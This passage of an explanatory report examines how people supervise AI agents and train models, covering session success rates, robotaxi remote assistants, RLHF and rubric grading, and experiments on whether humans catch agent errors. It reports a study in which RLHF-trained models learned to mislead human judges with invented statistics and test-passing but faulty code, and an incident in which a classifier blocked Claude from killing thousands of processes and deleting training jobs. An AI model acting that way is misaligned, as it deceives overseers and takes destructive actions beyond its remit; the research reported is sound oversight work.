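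A model also judged whether each session achieved the user's goal. A "verified" success also required at least one hard sign in the transcript, such as passing tests or code committed to the project's repository. The researchers called a session troubled if it contained clear evidence of a problem, such as an error or a failed test. They called a troubled session abandoned if it then failed without producing any code.

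| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success, troubled sessions | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned, troubled sessions | 19% | 5–7% |

The researchers compared sessions matched on kind of work, estimated value, subject, month and the user's broad occupational group, so the gap doesn't come simply from experts choosing easier jobs. Most of the gain came between the novice and intermediate levels, and deep mastery added only a little more.

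A background in software mattered even less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 per cent of the time and everyone else 29 per cent. Managers did slightly better than people in software occupations, but Anthropic's researchers note that managers may just be more likely to say when they have got what they asked for, and a user's explicit confirmation counts towards verified success. If the difference is real, it would fit Noah Smith's prediction that the typical worker will become a kind of boss who keeps AI on task.

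A more general weakness of the method is that a model rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. A user who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert, and if the tests pass, the session also looks more successful, though the code may be no better than a novice's. A session that goes badly can also make the user look like a novice, because Claude has more occasions to correct them. Some of the difference between 15 per cent and 28–33 per cent could come from the scoring, and it's hard to tell how much. The researchers checked their ratings against automatic records of code changes and against a stronger model, which agreed on a majority of sessions, but they consider many sessions too long and complex for human labels to establish whether the ratings are right.

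They also did not see what happened to the work afterwards. The session with the online shop's double charge could count as a verified success if the agent's own tests missed the error. And many sessions without hard evidence of success may have gone well.

### Runs with no user present

The study of expertise leaves out non-interactive use, in which a schedule or another program starts the agent and nobody exchanges messages with it. Anthropic calls this a substantial share of activity and has made measuring it a priority. Rates of interruption and plan rejection are meaningless for this kind of use because nobody is there to interrupt the agent or reject its plans. Anthropic's engineers explain that if the classifier blocks such an agent too many times, the software ends the run because no person is available to ask.

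The closest available evidence comes from the autonomy study, which also sampled 998,481 single actions by agents that use Claude through Anthropic's API, which connects customers' own software to the model. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73 per cent of these actions. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 73 per cent figure is an upper limit. A model assigned the labels, and when the researchers checked some by hand, its "no human" labels were nearly always right, but it sometimes labelled a human as involved when none was. For example, if an agent was only screening a user's message, the model could wrongly label the user as directing the work. So at least about a quarter of these actions had no person involved at that step, though some may have had a human check later, in a part of the customer's system that Anthropic can't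 observe.

Human involvement was also lower for complex work, which is harder to get right, though not necessarily dangerous. People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 per cent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. This may be partly because approving each step gets less practical as the steps multiply, and partly because complex tasks come mostly from experienced users, who approve less often anyway.

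All these figures describe one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, before automatic approval became the default. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions. Engineers can test code before release, but checking a legal brief or a diagnosis may take as much expertise as producing it, so supervision habits from coding may not carry over to such work.

### Inside the laboratories

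Supervision inside AI companies is important because they use agents to build their next models. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session to 3.3 times. Anthropic reports that the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months. Its staff now use automatic approval by default, with a classifier that can block actions. In one long session, the classifier stopped Claude from shutting down processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs and from making deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress.

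In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index. By the company's count, which relied on ratings by its own models, Claude led under 1 per cent of its AI research and development in February and 26 per cent in August, with people supervising. The index measures who leads the work, so even if the figures are accurate, an outsider cannot tell from them whether the supervisors check each experiment or read a summary at the end.

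OpenAI has published a more direct measure of supervision. On 6 September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a human to intervene. The figure leaves out failed tasks, some of which might have succeeded if a person had intervened. It also can't be compared with Anthropic's index, because a task that an agent leads may include any number of interventions.

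### Remote assistants for driverless cars

Driverless taxis are a rare case in which both supervisors and machines have been counted. Waymo, Alphabet's taxi company, employs remote assistants who respond when a car's software requests help with a confusing situation. They don't drive the cars or watch them continuously, and the software can reject their advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one assistant for about 43 cars, though not every car is on the road at once.

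Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours a week, or nearly 300 people working 40-hour weeks. Waymo gave over 400,000 rides a week, so each ride used, on average, less than two minutes of an assistant's time, including time spent waiting for calls.

The fleet has grown since. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, put it at roughly 4,000 cars in October and cited a report that Waymo wants 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, a fleet of that size would need about 470 assistants on duty. Waymo will need fewer if its cars request help less often, but outsiders don't know how often they do. US Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving companies for this figure in February, and all seven declined to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

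His office criticizes the industry, but its report contains some facts that the companies supplied. Half of Waymo's assistants work overseas and need only a local driving licence. Tesla allows its remote staff to drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour. Every company claimed that its cars would not follow dangerous advice, yet federal investigators found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after an assistant gave the car incorrect information.

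Waymo's ratio doesn't hold across the industry. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* describes a ride in a Tesla robotaxi in California, at a time when all of the company's robotaxis there still had one supervisor per car, a safety driver behind the wheel.

### Callers behind the agent

In some products, human workers also do some of the AI system's tasks. In September 2026, Meta launched an AI agent called Muse that can telephone businesses to book a haircut or ask for a quote. According to *Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, Meta had been testing human contractors for some of these calls and had switched the feature on for half of its employees. One employee read the transcript of a call about his internet bill and found that the contractor had made a racist reference.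 Others worried about private information reaching call centres.

A Meta vice-president admitted that starting the test without proper disclosure had been "a miss" and said the company had withdrawn the feature for now. She said its appeal was that human callers in some tests succeeded 95 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with an unspecified "lower percentage" for AI. Nobody outside Meta has checked these internal figures.

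The contractors did the agent's work in its place, which hardly counts as supervision, but they were needed partly because of a problem that supervision could not fix. Shivam recounts one employee's report that an insurance company kept hanging up once it recognised an AI caller. The company might hang up on a more capable model too.

Google had similar trouble with Duplex, its system for booking tables by telephone. In 2019 about a quarter of its calls began with a human caller, and 15 per cent of the rest needed a person to intervene, so people took part in roughly 36 per cent of all calls. The AI company Perplexity acknowledged "human oversight providing occasional support" for the shopping service it launched in 2024. Like the self-driving companies, it didn't disclose how often people stepped in.

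## Who supervises AI systems in training?

A language model starts out as a program that predicts the next word of a text. Its developers then shape its behavior through post-training, in which they reward some of its answers over others. In the first well-known systems, a few dozen contractors decided which answers to reward. Now AI judges and automatic tests do much of the grading, while people write the principles, tasks and marking criteria.

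### From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that score well under a reward learned from human comparisons. Researchers first tried it on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person picks the better of two short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the researchers fit a reward to those choices. OpenAI later applied the method to language. About 40 contractors from the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI helped turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT (Ouyang, Wu et al., *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

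The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Then, for about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so this work produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. OpenAI used them to train a reward model, a second network that gives an answer to a prompt a numerical score. In the last step, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person rated answers during this step, so the contractors' judgement influenced it only through the reward model.

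The reward model relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answer A has reward *r*(A) and answer B has reward *r*(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

This is the logistic function of the difference between the rewards. When the rewards are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. A difference of 1 gives 73 per cent and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the probability.

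Suppose raters compare two versions of the shop's retry code. Version A includes the identifier that prevents double charges, while version B is shorter and leaves it out. The reward model first gives A a reward of 1.0 and B 0.5, which predicts that 62 per cent of raters will choose A. If 80 out of 100 actually choose A, the fitting procedure widens the gap between the rewards towards 1.39, where the formula gives 80 per cent.

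But suppose the raters don't know that a bank may answer late, and 70 out of 100 choose B because it is easier to read. The best-fitting gap is then 0.85 in favour of B, and the last step of training makes the agent more likely to write code that charges customers twice. Hiring another thousand raters who know equally little about banks would make the estimate of that gap more precise but wouldn't improve the code.

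OpenAI also penalized the model when its wording drifted far from its starting point, because too much training against a reward model can produce answers that score well without being good. Raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned InstructGPT to "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". The contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. A separate group who had produced no training data liked InstructGPT about as much as the original contractors did, but they came from the same suppliers. *WebGPT* (2021), an earlier OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web, relied on a narrower group of 56 contractors, five of whom supplied about half the data.

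### Written principles in place of ratings

Human comparisons are expensive, and a developer that changes its mind about what it wants may have to spend time collecting new ones. *Constitutional AI* (2022) gives that delay as one reason for Anthropic's method of training an assistant to avoid harm without any human labels for harms. People wrote a short list of principles. A model answered a prompt, then repeatedly criticised its answer against one of the principles and rewrote it, and the developers trained it on the final versions. Next, a model read pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted the principles. Those choices replaced the contractors' comparisons about harm, and the rest of RLHF went on as usual.

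Training judgements that come from a model in this way are called AI feedback, and their main attraction is their low price. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, since updated, Lambert (2025) estimates that one human preference in 2026 costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10, while one from a leading model costs less than a cent. At those prices, 500,000 comparisons would cost at least $500,000 from people and under $5,000 from a model.

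Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has a lot of noise and little bias, while AI feedback has little noise and a lot of bias. Ten raters who read the shop's retry code will make different mistakes, many of which cancel out. An AI judge that overlooks late bank answers will probably overlook them in every comparison it makes, and the trained model will learn to overlook them too. Lambert advises newcomers to start with AI feedback but expects larger operations to add human data eventually. He also reports that companies across the industry regard their human data as a major technical advantage.

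### Tests and rubrics

For some tasks, a program can replace anyone's preference by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or by running code to see whether it passes its tests. Lambert's team named this approach "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in 2024, and he now counts it among the main areas of innovation in post-training. People still have choices to make. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that checking whether an answer is correct doesn't settle what else to reward, such as style or length, or by how much.

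Most office work has no answer key, so developers use rubrics, which are lists of criteria. An AI judge checks the criteria one at a time and combines the results into a single score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats an automatic test as the simplest rubric, one with a single criterion. With more criteria, the developer can weight each one by importance.

A payments expert might write this rubric for the retry code: all attempts at one charge carry the same identifier (5 points), the code handles a late response from the bank (5), the tests include a timeout (3), and the comments are clear (1). Code that meets only the last two criteria scores 4 out of 14. If the expert forgets to include the first two, the same code scores 4 out of 4. The expert's knowledge and omissions affect every attempt the model makes at the task, possibly thousands of them.

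Rubrics also vary in how much they leave to the AI judge. Lambert reproduces one for judging answers to a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Any competent judge can check that the answer lists "exactly five distinct artifacts". Another criterion asks for engaging language that stimulates curiosity, which leaves the judge nearly as much discretion as it would have without a rubric.

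AI models, rather than people, write many rubrics. Lambert reprints the instructions that developers give these models, including one that asks for 7 to 20 criteria per science question, with negative points for common mistakes. Expert-written rubrics are more expensive, but there is some evidence that they work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a study in which training on expert-written rubrics improved models of very different sizes, including on tests of AI agents that the training had not covered.

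*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) argues that experts can still find plenty for models to learn. In June 2026 the best model met every criterion on only 40.4 per cent of the paper's 75 tasks, and five models scored below 5 per cent. Surge AI, which hosts the leaderboard on its website, supplies human training data and so gains when models fail expert rubrics. The scoring is also strict, since a model that met each criterion 95 per cent of the time would pass all of a 20-item rubric only about 36 per cent of the time if its failures were independent.

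### What people still do

People still write the documents that say how a model should behave. Anthropic has kept updating the constitution it uses for its Claude models and has experimented with letting outside groups draft principles. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Lambert reports that OpenAI has trained reasoning models to refer directly to its safety policies. A small number of people can write these documents, which affect how the models behave for every user.

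Building tasks takes many more people. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, follows a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined a project run by the staffing company Mercor. Several hundred people on the project invented questions that users might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then listed in detail what made it ideal. One task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result.

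Research teams do the same on a smaller scale. For *ARISE-RL* (2026), six specialists in travel planning and academic research wrote rubrics using a handbook. The handbook required each criterion to be a single, independently verifiable claim with an explicit condition for passing. The specialists were colleagues of the researchers and received no extra pay.

People also settle the cases that are hard for AI judges. In *RLTHF* (2025), a model labelled two public sets of comparisons, one of chatbot conversations and one of summaries, and the researchers then sent selected cases to people. The resulting models used only 6 to 7 per cent of the human labels but did better than models trained on all of them. The full set of human labels contained errors and biases, which the selection partly removed, so the comparison was with ordinary human data rather than careful human data. Sending the same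 number of randomly chosen cases to people gave worse results than sending the selected ones.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, likewise found that human work made up only a couple of per cent of the final data but produced most of the improvement. Fewer than 20 trained annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, and together completed 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week. The paper reports under 500,000 fully human-verified pairs. Judging 500,000 pairs at 3,000 a week would take more than three years, so the annotators probably judged far fewer one by one.

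People also set the standards used to evaluate trained models. *Rubricon* (2026) trained copies of one model on rubrics from two automatic generators, then scored the results against rubrics that experts had written for other tasks. Because it used the experts' rubrics only for evaluation, it doesn't show whether training on them would have improved the model more. *RubricBench* (2026), which compares model-written rubrics with human ones, drew on nine expert annotators.

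### When raters can't tell

All of this work is only as good as the judgement behind it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this most clearly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which tests what happens when a model is trained to win the approval of people who can't easily check its work.

The researchers used two kinds of task with known answers. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle. They trained models with RLHF, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training without telling them which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers recruited on Upwork judged the answers, with three minutes per question. Ten students with Python programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes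 for each, and could run them. Judges earned more for correct verdicts.

For question answering, the researchers trained one model on a general reward learned from public votes on chatbot answers, and another on a reward learned from people's judgements on this task.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
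| Judges' error rate, before and after | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that judges approved, before and after | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, but people approved their work more often because it had become more convincing. With the task-specific reward, people judged the work less accurately than chance.

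The judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tried slightly more tests. But the trained models had learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and consistent arguments, whereas the earlier versions often contradicted themselves. The trained models' programs were also harder to read, which made the judges more likely to rely on a few simple tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its judge had written but only 26.8 per cent of the full test set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but usually failed the judge's first test.

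Nobody had told the models to deceive. When the researchers rewarded them for correct answers instead of approval, accuracy rose and the models misled people far less often, so the problem came from rewarding approval. A method that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception did little better than chance at detecting this behavior, though it had been almost perfect at detecting sabotage that researchers had planted on purpose.

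The experiment is a limited guide to today's systems. Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even then. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train on, so they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, imitating how the students had checked programs in a pilot. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the judges' skill or the time they had, so the experiment doesn't show how much an expert with several hours would have helped. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the size of the model. It requires only that raters tend to miss some kind of mistake and that the model is trained enough to learn to make it.

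Later work casts doubt on Lambert's rule that human data has little bias. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied the raters in two RLHF datasets. They found that people often give an answer when they have no real opinion, and that the resulting inconsistency skews in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

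Poor raters are hard to weed out in matters of preference because there is no correct label to check them against, a point *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) makes about the usual methods of quality control. A rater who disagrees with everyone else may be careless, or may know something the others don't.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* treats grading mistakes as less serious, and its subtitle describes post-training as "robust to erroneous rewards". This and Wen and colleagues' result could both be true, because random mistakes affect training differently from consistent ones. If a checker reverses its verdict at random in one case out of five, a correct answer gets an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2, so training still favours correct answers. If the checker always approves one particular kind of wrong answer, that kind gets as much reward as a correct answer would, and it may be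 easier to produce. A developer therefore needs to know which mistakes its graders make as well as how many.

In alignment research, help from other AI systems may not be enough to catch the errors that human raters miss. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing schemes, such as debate between AI systems, have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that aren't independent.

### The neglected science of rating

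Much depends on how raters judge AI outputs, but Voudouris and colleagues, some of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that the cognitive and social side of these judgements is "strikingly under-examined". They name five weak points: judgements that shift with context, values that people dispute, limited attention, difficulty imagining what would have happened otherwise, and checks that need expertise the checker lacks.

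Psychologists already know a good deal about some of the distortions in human judgement. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists three that researchers have rarely studied in people judging open-ended text. An irrelevant extra option can change which of two others people prefer. Seeing a number beforehand can pull people's numerical ratings towards it. And people often stop looking once they find something good enough.

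The first of these is a problem for the Bradley-Terry formula, which assumes that the choice between A and B depends only on their rewards. InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine answers at once. If a very poor answer in the list made a mediocre one look better, the reward model would have learned too high a reward for the mediocre answer. It is unknown how often this happened.

AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, lists questions about such worries that experiments could answer. One is whether it would help to give more weight to raters who say they are confident, or to let raters talk before they decide. More time per judgement might improve each one, but the developer would get fewer of them. Raters with an AI assistant might ignore it or follow it without question. Another question is whether a non-expert can recognise a trustworthy answer from its tone or crispness, as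 people sometimes do with human experts. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that relying on such signs is risky, since training can also improve the presentation of a wrong answer.

The case for more research is strong, though the people making it are largely cognitive scientists, whose own field would benefit. Companies may also already have some of the missing knowledge. Lambert describes a gap between the academic literature and the more opaque practices of industry, and a company that had learned how to get good judgements from raters would have commercial reasons not to publish its methods.

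### Lawyers, poets and crowd workers

Pay for this work now varies widely. Simple comparisons are at the low end and cost the *Skywork-Reward-V2* team between 10 and 70 cents each. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports rates at Mercor of up to $250 an hour for a dermatologist, $150 for a poet and $45 for a video editor who captions clips and rates generated videos. At the high end, recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). These are mostly advertised rates or maximums, so average earnings are probably lower.

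AI companies turned to professionals because training methods changed. According to 凤凰网, the industry worried that its chatbots sounded clever but weren't reliable enough to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. To get a similar check for financial analysis or advertising copy, AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who can define good work in detail. Mercor was founded in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies, but changed its business when AI developers kept asking it for such professionals. Investors have since valued it at $10 billion, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic.

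Many of the people who take this work have few better offers. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), they include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. One worker in Mint's report had lost his job as a motoring journalist after more than 20 years and had spent months applying for other jobs. AI had taken over much of the content marketing Katya used to do.

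Applicants for contract work at Mercor first talk to an AI interviewer, and those Mercor hires must install software that tracks their time. The company told Mint that the software also stops contractors from using AI to write their critiques of AI, which it had caught some of them doing. This matters to the developer because it pays perhaps a hundred times the price of an AI judgement to get a different point of view, and a contractor who pastes in a chatbot's opinion doesn't provide one.

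The work is rarely secure. Mint reports that projects may last weeks or even months, and the video editor it interviewed had worked on several over about six months. But Katya's project paused without warning two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. She had been saving for the deposit on a flat. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the first meeting, and she took it and worked until she had to sleep. Nobody had told her which company's model she was training.

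When work is irregular, a high hourly rate can still produce a low annual income. At $45 an hour, a full year of 40-hour weeks would bring in over $90,000, but twelve such weeks bring in $21,600. A lawyer who gets one 50-hour project a year at $400 an hour earns $20,000 from it, a useful supplement to their main income.

Generalist raters are the most at risk of losing work, because their comparisons are the cheapest to replace with AI feedback. Experts are safer while models still fail their rubrics, but developers can keep using a finished rubric to grade a model's work long after the expert who wrote it has left the project. Whether new tasks will appear fast enough to keep these experts employed depends on the wider economy. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes the business of paying professionals to teach their jobs to AI as both a bonanza and bleak.

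The size of this workforce is hard to estimate. Mint reports that Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, while 凤凰网 cites the company's claim that about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. Neither figure accounts for hours worked. If 30,000 people each worked ten hours a week, they would do the work of 7,500 people working 40 hours.

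## Can people catch the mistakes of AI systems?

The paid judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment only had to decide whether an output was right, and they still approved many wrong ones. Supervising an AI agent at work is harder in some ways, because the supervisor has her own work to finish, nobody tells her which step to examine, and almost everything the agent does is fine.

### Why it is hard to watch a reliable machine

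In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automatic equipment takes over the routine work that keeps operators in practice and aware of the system's state, leaving them unpractised when they have to handle unusual failures. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Attention can lapse within an afternoon, much sooner than skills, which may take years to fade.

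Suppose one in 1,000 of a coding agent's commands is dangerous, and the engineer at the online shop approves 100 commands a day. She will see a dangerous one about every ten working days. If a better agent cuts the rate to one in 10,000, she will see one about every five months, after approving about 10,000 harmless commands.

An engineer reviewing an AI agent's work can approve a mistake because of automation bias or approval fatigue. She can also become complacent after a long run of successes, or anchor on the agent's answer if she sees it before forming her own. These problems need different remedies, since an engineer who is well rested can still anchor on the agent's answer.

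Developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described growing less careful, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or hurry more than trust, which is a problem for tools that learn what to allow from past approvals.

Often the approval prompt gives people too little information to catch a mistake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information (a few reports had both problems). A request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains, so a user could read the prompt carefully and still not know what the script will do. *Reframing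 LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that the most informative displays, such as a before-and-after view of a file, accompany edits and plans. Most approval prompts show only a single line of raw command.

Finished work is easier to inspect, but there is a lot of it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers rarely watched agents in real time. They relied on reviewing the code afterwards, which they found harder to read than their own. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how the code worked to make a change as small as a font size. When an agent fixed a mistake, developers felt they had to review everything again, because the fix might have changed other parts too. One developer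 read and approved every line in serious projects, while others let agents run freely on prototypes.

Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make people check more. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 201 developers, of whom 73 per cent knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The 65 developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm did this more often than the others for six of the seven types of action. One would hope for the opposite, though the data are self-reported and these developers may be relying on other safeguards.

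### Does adding a person improve the result?

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that reported how well people alone, the AI system alone, and the two together performed. To compare results as different as diagnostic accuracy and essay quality, it used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium.

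People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would land at about the 41st percentile of the stronger party's solo scores. On the measures used, it would usually have been better to find out which was stronger and let it work alone.

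The average conceals a sharp division. Where people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both, with a *g* of 0.46. Where the AI system was better, adding a person made the result worse, with a *g* of −0.54. One set of experiments used the same interface and an equally accurate AI system for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
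| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule an AI system. With the hotel reviews, people would have done best by always accepting the system's answer, but they had no way of knowing that.

Combinations showed a loss on decisions, where people choose from fixed options (*g* of −0.27), and a gain when people were creating something (0.19), though the gain was not distinguishable from zero. In over 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's input, which is roughly what an engineer does when she approves an agent's command. Showing people the system's explanation or its level of confidence made no significant difference.

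The same three researchers have since repeated their analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 peer-reviewed papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Results were better where people and AI divided the work, for example by taking different sub-tasks. Unlike in the earlier analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Both findings are exploratory. AI agents also did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage.

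Supervisors may still be useful despite these results, because they are seldom there to raise average accuracy. An engineer who wrongly refuses fifty harmless commands but stops one that would have deleted the customer database has a poor average, yet she has prevented a serious loss. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective: a person takes over when the system fails, detects its errors, or works with it so well that together they outperform either alone. The meta-analyses test only the third, so they don't measure what matters in the engineer's case, which is whether she notices the dangerous command.

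### One dangerous command

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode.

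The testers refused 13.6 per cent of the commands and the classifier blocked 89 per cent. Anthropic's figures for the overlap are enough to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a refusal or a block is enough to stop a command, the testers and the classifier together would catch 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6 per cent. The testers would have to read every prompt to add about half a percentage point to what the classifier catches alone.

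If the testers and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, and the two together would have reached 90.5 per cent. The testers caught only 6, so the commands that got past the classifier were evidently harder for people as well. This weakens the hope that a human checker will make usefully different mistakes from an AI system. But the overlap lowered the combined rate by less than one percentage point. The testers added little mainly because they caught few commands of any kind. A reviewer who caught half of the classifier's misses would bring the total to 94.5 per cent, which might well be worth paying for.

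The testers' detection rate also fell during the sessions, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. This looks like approval fatigue. But the testers missed five in six dangerous commands even when they were fresh, so tiredness can't explain most of the failure.

There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to working engineers. Anthropic commissioned the study and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they may reasonably have worried less about a deletion than they would in their own company's database. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.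 In Anthropic's earlier test on real actions, false alarms were rare, but misses were more common than here. An engineer guarding her own live system would probably do better than 13.6 per cent. The experiment can't show how much better, but she would need a far higher score to match the classifier on commands this blatant.

### Checking an agent's work

Many faults, like the double charge in the shop's retry code, are harder to see than a dangerous command displayed in the prompt. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) studied mistakes of this kind with 36 people who knew some Python. Each completed six small programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the supplied checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect, such as a mishandled edge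 case. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants readily dealt with the visible failures but found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39 per cent). In 79 per cent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, and they were nearly as confident in these cases as when they were right.

More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that people don't learn to check code just by delegating a lot of it. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it,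 but part of that gap must be the time spent fixing the defect after finding it.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of agents that operate a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran several tasks at once in Microsoft's Magentic-UI, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. Putting a pizza in an online basket went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, while working out whether a family would save money with annual aquarium passes went wrong in ten of twelve. In six of those aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of the three got the right answer.

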